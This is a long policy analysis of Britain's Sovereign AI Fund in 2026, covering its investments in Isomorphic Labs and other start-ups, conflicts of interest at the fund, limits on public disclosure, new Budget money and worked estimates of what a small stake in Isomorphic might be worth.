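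The minister agreed that this was important. She pointed to public computing power, government contracts and AI growth zones, where the state helps companies build data centres. These may make Britain more attractive, but none of them obliges a company to stay. She also cited foreign direct investment into the country, which was an odd answer to a question about losing companies to foreign owners, because the statistics on such investment include takeovers of British companies.

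Another peer asked when ministers would reform G-Cloud, the catalogue through which public bodies buy cloud services. The peer said the fund's chair had promised start-ups a guaranteed route to government contracts, yet Narayan had admitted that selling to the government was too hard for small companies. The minister gave no date. She said that work on making the government an early customer was continuing, and that officials do not choose or exclude suppliers purely because of their nationality. Under that rule, the fund can introduce a British company to a public buyer, but the buyer cannot prefer it just for being British.

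Baroness Berger named seven countries that were paying for national AI models, including France, South Korea and Ukraine, and asked whether the fund would invest in a British one. The minister listed the fund's five priority areas, which include new kinds of model, but did not commit the government to building a national one. When another peer complained about relying on the "powerful tech bros of America", the minister said that Britain benefits from international suppliers and needs "capability, access and influence". She wanted to reduce dependence in fields where Britain could realistically develop an advantage.

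This is a reasonable position for a country of Britain's size, and few of the countries on Berger's list can expect to match the best American models. But in the Anthropic case that Darling described, a foreign government's decision interrupted access, and investing in British drug design would not have restored it. The fund could reduce that kind of dependence only by backing suppliers that could take over, such as makers of chips or general-purpose models, and Isomorphic is not one of them.

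Peers also asked about cloud computing and open models. The minister referred the concern about cloud computing to the competition regulator, which was preparing an investigation of Microsoft's business software, and said that infrastructure was one of the fund's priorities. She did not feel able to give a definite government view on whether Britain should build an open model with its allies.

A peer asked the minister either to confirm that the fund would not support companies that train on unlicensed work anywhere in the world or to reply in writing. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, so a company may avoid it by training its models abroad. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its main training claim against the AI company Stability AI because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

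The minister said that training on copyrighted work in Britain requires a licence unless an exception applies, and that supported companies must obey "applicable UK law". Recipients of computing time must also comply with copyright law in the supported work. She did not rule out support for a company that had trained on unlicensed work in another country. Baroness Lloyd of Effra had told the Lords in April that the fund operates commercially and within existing law. Copyright matters less for Isomorphic, which trains its models largely on scientific data, than for companies that train on books, pictures or music.

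### How many of the companies are American

Darling also found that more than one in three of the companies backed by the fund were American-owned. EMEA Finance still counted nine supported companies in late July. If Darling was counting the same nine, at least four must have been American-owned.

Darling did not name them. Isomorphic would be among them under the ordinary meaning of ownership, because its filings list Alphabet as its controller. The others may have an American owner only on paper. Many British start-ups create a holding company in the United States because American investors prefer to buy shares in one. That company then owns the London business, even if the British founders hold most of the shares and make the decisions.

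Start-ups like these could have the fund pay their legal fees for becoming British companies, a change Kendall (2026) called a "flip" in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*. Lawyers can replace a founder's American holding company with a British one in a few months, though the tax can be awkward, but they cannot replace Isomorphic's American parent, Alphabet, unless it gives up control.

The count of American owners is therefore hard to interpret without their names. If most are holding companies that founders control, the count overstates how many decisions people in America make. The lack of conditions is the more serious finding because it also affects companies that are wholly British today, whose founders could sell to an American buyer next year without breaking any promise to the fund.

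### Ashman's appointment and interests

On 13 May, the day after the government announced the Isomorphic investment, an MP asked how it had made sure that merit, and not "personal or political connections", decided who would lead the fund. Suzanne Ashman, the new managing partner, is married to Tony Blair's eldest son, Euan. Narayan replied that she had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a three-month, five-stage competition, and that it was a civil service appointment in which ministers had no part. A reply on 5 June to a second question about the process began with the same account (UK Parliament, 2026).

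Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), a page dated May, added some detail about her appointment. Members of the Sovereign AI team, other officials and outside experts had interviewed her, and the recruiters had called a number of her former colleagues. Despite its title, the page lists none of her interests and only restates the rule that she steps aside from decisions that might conflict with them.

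This rule is sensible and common, and a fund that wants experienced investors can hardly do without it. But outsiders cannot check that an official has stepped aside from the right decisions unless they know what she owns. And because Ashman chairs the committee that approves investments, the people who decide in her absence may include some who work for her.

The government has been more open about other technology investors in public roles. It published an itemised declaration for Ian Hogarth, the chair of its AI Safety Institute, which named his venture firm, Plural, and six companies of which he was a director. It also published terms requiring Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan that led to the fund, to declare the interests of close family members as well as his own. Neither role involved buying shares for the state.

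Charlie Williamson's *Revealed* (2026), published by The Nerve on 4 December, reported that the news site had asked the department in October whether Ashman had investments in AI companies. The department, by then DBIST, refused to answer because finding the information would cost too much, but mistakenly attached the private disclosure of her interests to its email. It later asked the site to delete the documents.

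The disclosure, dated 10 November, listed carried interest in 17 investment vehicles set up by Ashman's former employers, LocalGlobe and Latitude. Carried interest is the share of a fund's profits that goes to the people who manage it. According to Williamson, three of the 17 relate to CuspAI and Olix, two companies the Sovereign AI Fund later backed, and Ashman also had a direct personal investment in a third company the fund supports. LocalGlobe and Latitude first invested in CuspAI and Olix in 2024, when Ashman was a partner.

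Owning these interests is not wrongdoing, and the parliamentary questions did not allege any. Venture investors often keep their carried interest when they change jobs, and may find it hard to sell. Most people with the experience to run the fund would have some. Recusal can stop an official from steering public money towards a company in which she has an interest, but she would still gain if her colleagues approved the investment and the company's value rose. To prevent that, the government would have to ask her to sell the interest or give up the gains from companies the fund supports, which might put off good candidates. A simpler remedy would be to publish the relevant interests and a record of the decisions from which she stepped aside.

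James Wise, the fund's chair, is in a similar position, but the May declaration covers only Ashman. In July, EMEA Finance still described him as a partner at Balderton Capital, which invests in European start-ups. Balderton could own part of a company that the fund is considering, or want to join the same round. Wise has less direct power over the fund's investments than Ashman, but unlike her, he still works at his firm.

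None of these firms is among the investors that Isomorphic named in May, so the Isomorphic deal does not raise the same concern. Narayan's reply of 22 May does not make clear whether Ashman had started work when the committee approved the deal.

### What Parliament can find out

The fund withholds the size of its investments as commercially sensitive. When it invests in an ordinary British start-up, the public can often work out roughly what it paid from company filings. A British company that issues new shares must report the number and price to Companies House within a month, and a private company must also give details of its shareholders every year. If Isomorphic sold its shares through an American parent, those rules did not apply. The public may therefore know less about this investment than about any of the fund's others, even though foreign ownership matters most in this case.

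Public bodies must enter most subsidies above £100,000 in an online database, but the deals are also left out of it because purchases on market terms are not subsidies. The database may therefore include a company that received a modest grant but omit one that received £10 million of investment.

Freedom of information law offers another, limited way to obtain information. A department that withholds commercial information must normally show that secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure, and the person asking can appeal to a regulator and then a tribunal. But the department can refuse without weighing the public interest if finding the information would cost more than £600, or about 24 hours of staff time. The Nerve's request about Ashman was refused on cost grounds.

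Parliament has stronger powers than journalists do. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, can read their confidential papers and report on whether they spent money well. Committees of MPs can take evidence in private. Parliament could use these powers to examine the price of the Isomorphic shares without revealing it to the company's competitors. Both methods are slow, however, and auditors tend to study whole programmes instead of single deals, often years after the decisions.

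Some confidentiality is justified, mainly about prices. If founders could see what the fund had paid for similar companies, it would be harder to negotiate a good price for the taxpayer, and some companies might refuse its money. Disclosing a promise to keep a laboratory in London would not reveal what a company is worth, and the company would probably welcome the publicity. Ministers have told Parliament that they will judge value for money partly by how well the fund anchors companies in Britain, as Narayan explained in May. MPs cannot assess that for Isomorphic without knowing what, if anything, the company agreed to do.

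The case for keeping prices secret also weakens with time. Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for the fund, told EMEA Finance that the fund would make a return for the Exchequer. The government could let Parliament check this by publishing the portfolio's total cost and estimated value each year. When the fund had only three investments, those totals might have revealed too much about each company, but they would reveal less as the portfolio grew. The government could also disclose what it paid for a stake once the company had raised money again, because the old price would then be of little use to competitors.

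## Later investments, new money and a second Isomorphic round, July to November 2026

By the end of November 2026, the fund's portfolio was several times larger than in May, and Isomorphic had raised money again. The government still kept the size of its individual investments secret.

After May the fund bought shares in at least six more companies, and on 17 November it invested in Isomorphic a second time. As it had with Isomorphic, the fund joined very large funding rounds at three of the new companies, which were raising hundreds of millions of pounds or dollars. The other companies in the table below are start-ups that their founders set up independently, whereas Isomorphic began inside Alphabet, which still controls it.

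### The companies that followed

The table covers five of the six new companies and the second Isomorphic round. The sixth company was Augur, another start-up.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Field | Round | Valuation | Other investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | CuspAI | AI for designing new materials | Series B, $450 million | Probably over $1 billion | None |
| 3 August | OLIX | Chips for running AI models | Nine figures | Over $1 billion | None |
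| 5 November | Potential Sciences | AI and physics for designing chemicals | Seed, eight figures | Not stated | Twin Path Ventures, Nauta Capital, Patrick Collison |
| 11 November | Fractile | Chips for running AI models | Series C, over £500 million | Over £5 billion | British Business Bank, CapitalG, Lightspeed, Redpoint |
| 17 November | Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Series C, $5 billion | Undisclosed; press reports of about $50 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet |
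| 23 November | Agon | Testing AI for defence | Series A, $70 million | $450 million | National Security Strategic Investment Fund, Northzone, Lakestar, Lux Capital |

The table has no column for the state's money because the government does not comment on individual figures, according to *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026). Officials still described £1 million to £10 million as typical. In late November £10 million was worth about $13 million, which is about 3 per cent of CuspAI's round, less than 2 per cent of Fractile's and nearly a fifth of Agon's. It would have bought 2.9 per cent of Agon.

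The fund's money probably matters most at Potential Sciences, the smallest of the five start-ups by money raised. Its eight-figure round could be as little as 10 million, in which case £5 million would be around half of it. The company also received time on the public supercomputers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). It works on the same problem as Isomorphic but takes a different approach. Its founder, Hatem Helal, believes that AI has already learned nearly everything it can about drugs from existing laboratory results, so the company calculates new data from the laws of physics. Helal described its software as 100 times more efficient than what came before. If he is right about the efficiency, the company will be able to run many calculations with a modest award of public computing time.

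CuspAI and OLIX look more like Isomorphic, in that neither was obviously short of money. CuspAI, headquartered in Cambridge, uses AI to propose materials with particular properties, for example for batteries or for removing long-lasting pollutants from water. When Sovereign AI (2026) announced the investment, it credited the company's chief executive with building two "unicorn" companies, presumably including this one. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year, before the state invested, according to the Cabinet Office. CuspAI and OLIX are also the two companies linked to the managing partner's carried interest.

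### Did the fund put "hundreds of millions" into Fractile?

Fractile, a company based in London and Bristol, designs chips meant to run AI models faster and with less energy. Shortly before Fractile announced its funding round, The Telegraph reported that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds" in the company. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeated the report, which put the whole round at about $700 million and the company's valuation at $6.5 billion.

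The newspaper was roughly right about the round. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reports that Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, gave the total as $720 million and that Reuters reported a valuation of $7 billion. Ministers put the round at over £500 million and the valuation at over £5 billion in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). But the main text of their announcement does not support the newspaper's claim about the fund, because it names two state investors, the fund and the British Business Bank, without saying how much each invested.

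"Hundreds of millions" means at least £200 million. That would be 20 times the fund's usual maximum, two-fifths of its original money and more than a third of Fractile's round. It would also be four times the £49.8 million that DSIT had set aside for the fund's financial assets in 2026–27. Even with the whole £60 million budget line for British Technology Investments, the company that buys the fund's shares, the total was only £109.8 million. The October Budget provided more, but the fund would still have had to spend nearly all of its money for the year on one company.

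The report was therefore probably wrong about who was paying. The British Business Bank is a more likely source of a large sum, since the Treasury expected it to invest around £2.5 billion a year. The Telegraph may have counted the bank's money as the fund's, or mistaken the size of the whole round for the state's investment. The board of British Technology Investments may still have approved an exceptional purchase, as its rules allow. If it did, the fund took a far bigger risk on Fractile than its published limits suggest, and Parliament should be told. If the fund invested no more than £10 million, it owns at most 0.2 per cent of the company.

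Tech.eu's *Lightspeed and Alphabet's CapitalG back Fractile in £500M plus funding round* (2026) noted that Fractile raised the money before its chips had reached the market. CapitalG belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Isomorphic, so the British state was again investing alongside Alphabet, though this time in a company Alphabet does not control.

Ministers presented the deal as a way to depend less on "fragile overseas supply chains". This is only partly convincing. A successful British chip would give customers an alternative to American designs. But Britain has no factory that makes the most advanced processors, and companies that design them usually have to order them from Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries of British-designed chips too.

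### A new department and new ministers

DSIT, which had run the fund since its launch, ceased to exist during the summer. It was still publishing documents in July, but on 3 August the government announced the OLIX investment under the names of the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business and Trade. By 31 August, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) was operating. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work across departments, published most of the fund's later announcements. Lord Vallance, a former science minister, now chaired an AI taskforce for the prime minister.

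Most of the politicians responsible had changed too. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Rachel Reeves was Chancellor when she announced the £500 million in March (Learmouth, 2026, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*), but John Healey held the post by the end of August. Kendall had launched the fund as technology secretary. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was the cabinet minister who welcomed the Fractile deal in November. Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister, and Joséphine Kant was still working on the fund's investments.

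The emphasis on chips predated the new ministers. The fund first bought shares in April, in Callosum, which makes software for combining different chips. On 8 June DSIT published the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), whose foreword argued that Britain could not lead in AI without leading in the hardware it runs on. A later government plan for the digital industries linked the hardware plan and the fund to "national resilience and security". The new ministers continued this policy, and the fund bought shares in two chip designers within four months.

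The fund moved further into defence. Cosine, which received computing time in April, already made coding tools for defence customers, but Agon was the first defence company in the table. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, founded it with Junaid Hussain. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield", a simulation in which armed forces can test AI systems more cheaply than in real exercises. They could use it to check, for example, whether a system still works after an enemy has cut its communications. Constant noted in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) that the purchase was the fund's first alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, an older state fund for technology with security uses.

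The Agon investment also shows how loosely ministers use the word "sovereign". They said it would strengthen Britain's own capabilities, while Constant said the company, which has a second office in Berlin, was building its systems "in Europe, for Europe". The two aims are compatible as long as Britain and its neighbours want the same things from Agon. If they don't, the fund could not use its stake of perhaps 3 per cent to make the company serve the British army first.

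"Reindustrialisation" is harder to assess, because the word may reflect how the new government talked more than what it invested in. Officials used it for OLIX, which designs hardware, and then repeated almost the same sentence for Potential Sciences, which writes chemistry software. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also presents cheaper electricity as the means to "reindustrialise the country". The fund was still investing in medicine in November, when its purchases included two drug-design companies.

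### Contracts for start-ups

On 31 August Healey opened the first competitions under a £100 million scheme for buying AI products that public services need. He did so at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes four challenges:

- software to automate work and coordinate care in the National Health Service
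- technology that makes AI computing more efficient
- secure ways to connect data and AI across the armed forces
- tools for testing the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves

The scheme is for products that are past early research but untested in real conditions. Small companies often fail to win public contracts at this stage because officials ask for a record of past sales or large cash reserves. The scheme lets departments pay partly upfront, and companies keep the intellectual property they create, so they can sell the finished product elsewhere.

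Britain has long had a programme in which departments pay small firms to develop new products and let them keep the rights, although ministers called the competition the first of its kind. The link to a state investor is newer, and it could create conflicts of interest because the Sovereign AI team helps assess applications. OLIX and Fractile could plausibly enter the computing challenge, and Agon the defence one. If any of them did, team members would be judging a company in which the fund owned shares against rivals in which it did not. The government said that departments and independent experts would also assess applications, and that all assessors would use published criteria. Excluding the investment staff from such cases would be a stronger safeguard.

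A public contract could help a start-up more than a small investment would. But £100 million has to cover these four challenges and others that ministers plan to add, and a department does not have to buy the finished product even if a trial succeeds.

### Pension savings

In June, ministers had also promised pension reforms to get more of the country's savings into growing British companies. This matters to the fund, which can help start a company but cannot pay for its later rounds. None of the investors named in the four November deals was a British pension fund, although pension funds may have money in some of the venture firms that took part.

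In an earlier agreement, in May 2025, 17 large workplace pension providers said they would try to put at least 10 per cent of their main funds into private assets by 2030, with half of that in Britain. A provider managing £25 billion would need to hold £1.25 billion of British private assets to meet the target, two and a half times the Sovereign AI Fund's original money.

Much of that would go into property and infrastructure instead of AI companies. Pension providers also have to act in the interests of their savers, who might do better with foreign investments. Venture capital also costs much more to manage than the listed shares that most workplace pensions hold. Pension reform could still do more than the fund to keep large technology companies British-owned, but only over many years. It came too late to affect who bought shares in Isomorphic in 2026.

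### More money in the October Budget

Four days before the Budget of 28 October, Healey announced another £60 million to improve the fund's ability to invest directly in British companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). He also gave the fund a new focus area, Physical and Industrial AI, which according to Wraight covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. Koopman reported on Budget day that the Budget had confirmed the £60 million (*Budget 2026*, 2026).

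The Cabinet Office later gave a different figure, putting the increase at £140 million in its announcement about Agon on 23 November. The fund's total would be £560 million on the earlier figure and £640 million on the later one. The larger figure could include money for grants or computing as well as for shares, but this is a guess. The £80 million difference is more than DSIT had set aside for the fund's financial assets in a whole year.

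Even the smaller increase may be significant. If only about £199 million of the original £500 million was for buying shares, as DSIT's spending plans suggest, another £60 million would raise that amount by 30 per cent and pay for six investments of £10 million.

The fund was nevertheless a small part of the Budget's spending on AI. Koopman put the whole package at more than £700 million, much of it for protection against dangerous uses of the technology. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for risks, received £120 million, a programme against biological threats received £165 million, and there was also money for chip design in Edinburgh. Koopman reported that Healey, in his Budget speech, presented AI as the field where Britain most clearly needs the state. Healey evidently thought the state's role there was mostly security.

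### Isomorphic raises $5 billion

Press reports of a new Isomorphic round began less than five months after the Series B. On 8 October, *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of early talks at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. Isomorphic Labs announced the Series C on 17 November. The company raised $5 billion, more than twice as much as in May. MoveTheNeedle.news put the total from its three announced rounds at $7.7 billion.

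Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, co-led the round. A third, Andreessen Horowitz, took part, and Alphabet made what the company called a "continued significant investment". All the other investors from May, including the Sovereign AI Fund, also bought shares. Isomorphic again did not disclose how much the British state paid.

Isomorphic also did not disclose its valuation. According to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*, Bloomberg had reported earlier in November that the round would value the company at about $50 billion. That figure may well be close, but neither the company nor the government has confirmed it.

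The round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted more shares than the company was selling. This is the clearest evidence yet on additionality. In May there was good reason to think that Isomorphic could easily have replaced the fund's money. In November the fund's purchase probably just left slightly fewer shares for other investors, who were apparently ready to buy more than they could get. The taxpayer may still profit, but it is very hard to see how the purchase helped the company.

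Isomorphic intended to spend the money on its AI models, more research into the causes of disease, and the staff and systems it needed to run clinical trials. It also planned "global infrastructure" for AI-led biology. It did not commit to putting any of this in Britain.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had more than 20 drug programmes, compared with 17 in May. The company also reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and in its work with partners. It did not publish the data with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how good the results were. Hassabis wanted to extend the work from small molecules to almost every type of drug, and eventually to design "hundreds of drugs a year".

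No patient had yet received a drug designed by Isomorphic. In January Hassabis had expected the first clinical trials by the end of 2026, after missing what most people had understood to be a 2025 target. In November he would not give Bloomberg a new date. He said the company was on track with its submissions to regulators, which must approve trials before they start, and would have more to announce in 2027. A delay of a few months would mean little for a medicine that takes ten years to develop, but Isomorphic's reported valuation had risen to tens of billions of dollars without any evidence from patients. Bloomberg noted that no regulator had yet approved a drug designed by AI.

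### What a £10 million stake would look like after the new round

The effect on the British stake depends on what the fund paid in May and on the Series B and Series C valuations, none of which are public. The example below assumes that the fund invested £10 million in May, then worth $13.5 million, and that the Series B valued Isomorphic at $20 billion including the new money. It also assumes that the reported $50 billion valuation for the Series C includes the new money, and that the company issued no other shares between the two rounds.

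After the Series B, the fund would have owned 13.5 ÷ 20,000, or 0.0675 per cent, of the company. The Series C investors paid $5 billion for new shares in a company valued at $50 billion, so they received 10 per cent of the enlarged company and everyone else's percentage fell by a tenth. The fund's original shares would now amount to 0.0675 × 0.9, or about 0.061 per cent.

The fund would own a smaller percentage of a much more valuable company. At a $50 billion valuation, its shares would be worth about $30.4 million, 2.25 times what it paid. At November's exchange rate of about $1.31 to the pound, that would be £23.3 million, a paper gain of £13.3 million. About £0.8 million of the gain would come from the fall in the pound since May.

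The result changes a lot with the Series B valuation, as the next table shows.

| Series B valuation | Stake after Series B | Stake after Series C | Paper value in November | Multiple of the price paid, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.135% | 0.122% | £46.5 million | 4.5 |
| $20 billion | 0.068% | 0.061% | £23.3 million | 2.25 |
| $30 billion | 0.045% | 0.041% | £15.5 million | 1.5 |

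The fund bought more shares in November, so its real percentage will have fallen by less than this, and may have risen. To stay at 0.0675 per cent in the main example, it would have had to buy 0.0675 per cent of the new shares, for about £2.6 million. A second investment of £10 million would have raised its stake to about 0.087 per cent. It would have bought only 0.026 per cent of the company, well under half of what the first £10 million bought, because each share cost 2.25 times as much.

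A follow-on investment can be sensible if the fund thinks the shares will keep rising, but it also puts more public money into one company. Two £10 million investments would total 4 per cent of the fund's original £500 million.

### Why a paper gain is not yet a return

A gain of £13 million in six months would look impressive in an annual report, but the fund would receive no cash until it sold its shares, which have no public market. It might find a private buyer before a flotation or takeover, but private companies commonly restrict such sales, and buyers often ask for a discount.

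The valuation is also a less reliable guide to the company's worth than a stock market price. Investors in a new round agree a price for the shares they are buying, and the press multiplies this by the total number of shares. But the new shares often carry extra rights, such as a stronger liquidation preference, which make them worth more than older ones. In a 2020 paper, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined the terms of 135 American companies with valuations above $1 billion and estimated that the headline figures were on average 48 per cent higher than the companies' worth.

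Drug companies can lose value quickly because a single failed trial may wipe out years of work. Exscientia, an Oxford company that also designed medicines with AI, listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion. Three years later an American rival, Recursion, agreed to buy it for about $688 million. Most of the profit an investor had on paper at the listing would have been gone by then. Isomorphic has far more money than Exscientia had, and possibly better technology, but its drugs still have to pass the same tests.

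Even a realised profit on Isomorphic would be weak evidence of whether the fund as a whole was working. Judging that requires comparing everything the fund receives over ten years or more with everything it spends. A £13 million gain would offset one complete loss of £10 million and part of another.

The profit would be an even poorer measure of whether the fund had met its main aims. The fund supplied so little of the money that Isomorphic's valuation would presumably have risen in the same way without it. The shares would also gain value if the company succeeded by opening its new laboratories in Massachusetts and running its trials in American hospitals. Ministers said they would judge the fund partly by how well it anchors companies in Britain. To do that, they would need to know how many people Isomorphic hires in London and where it spends the $5 billion.
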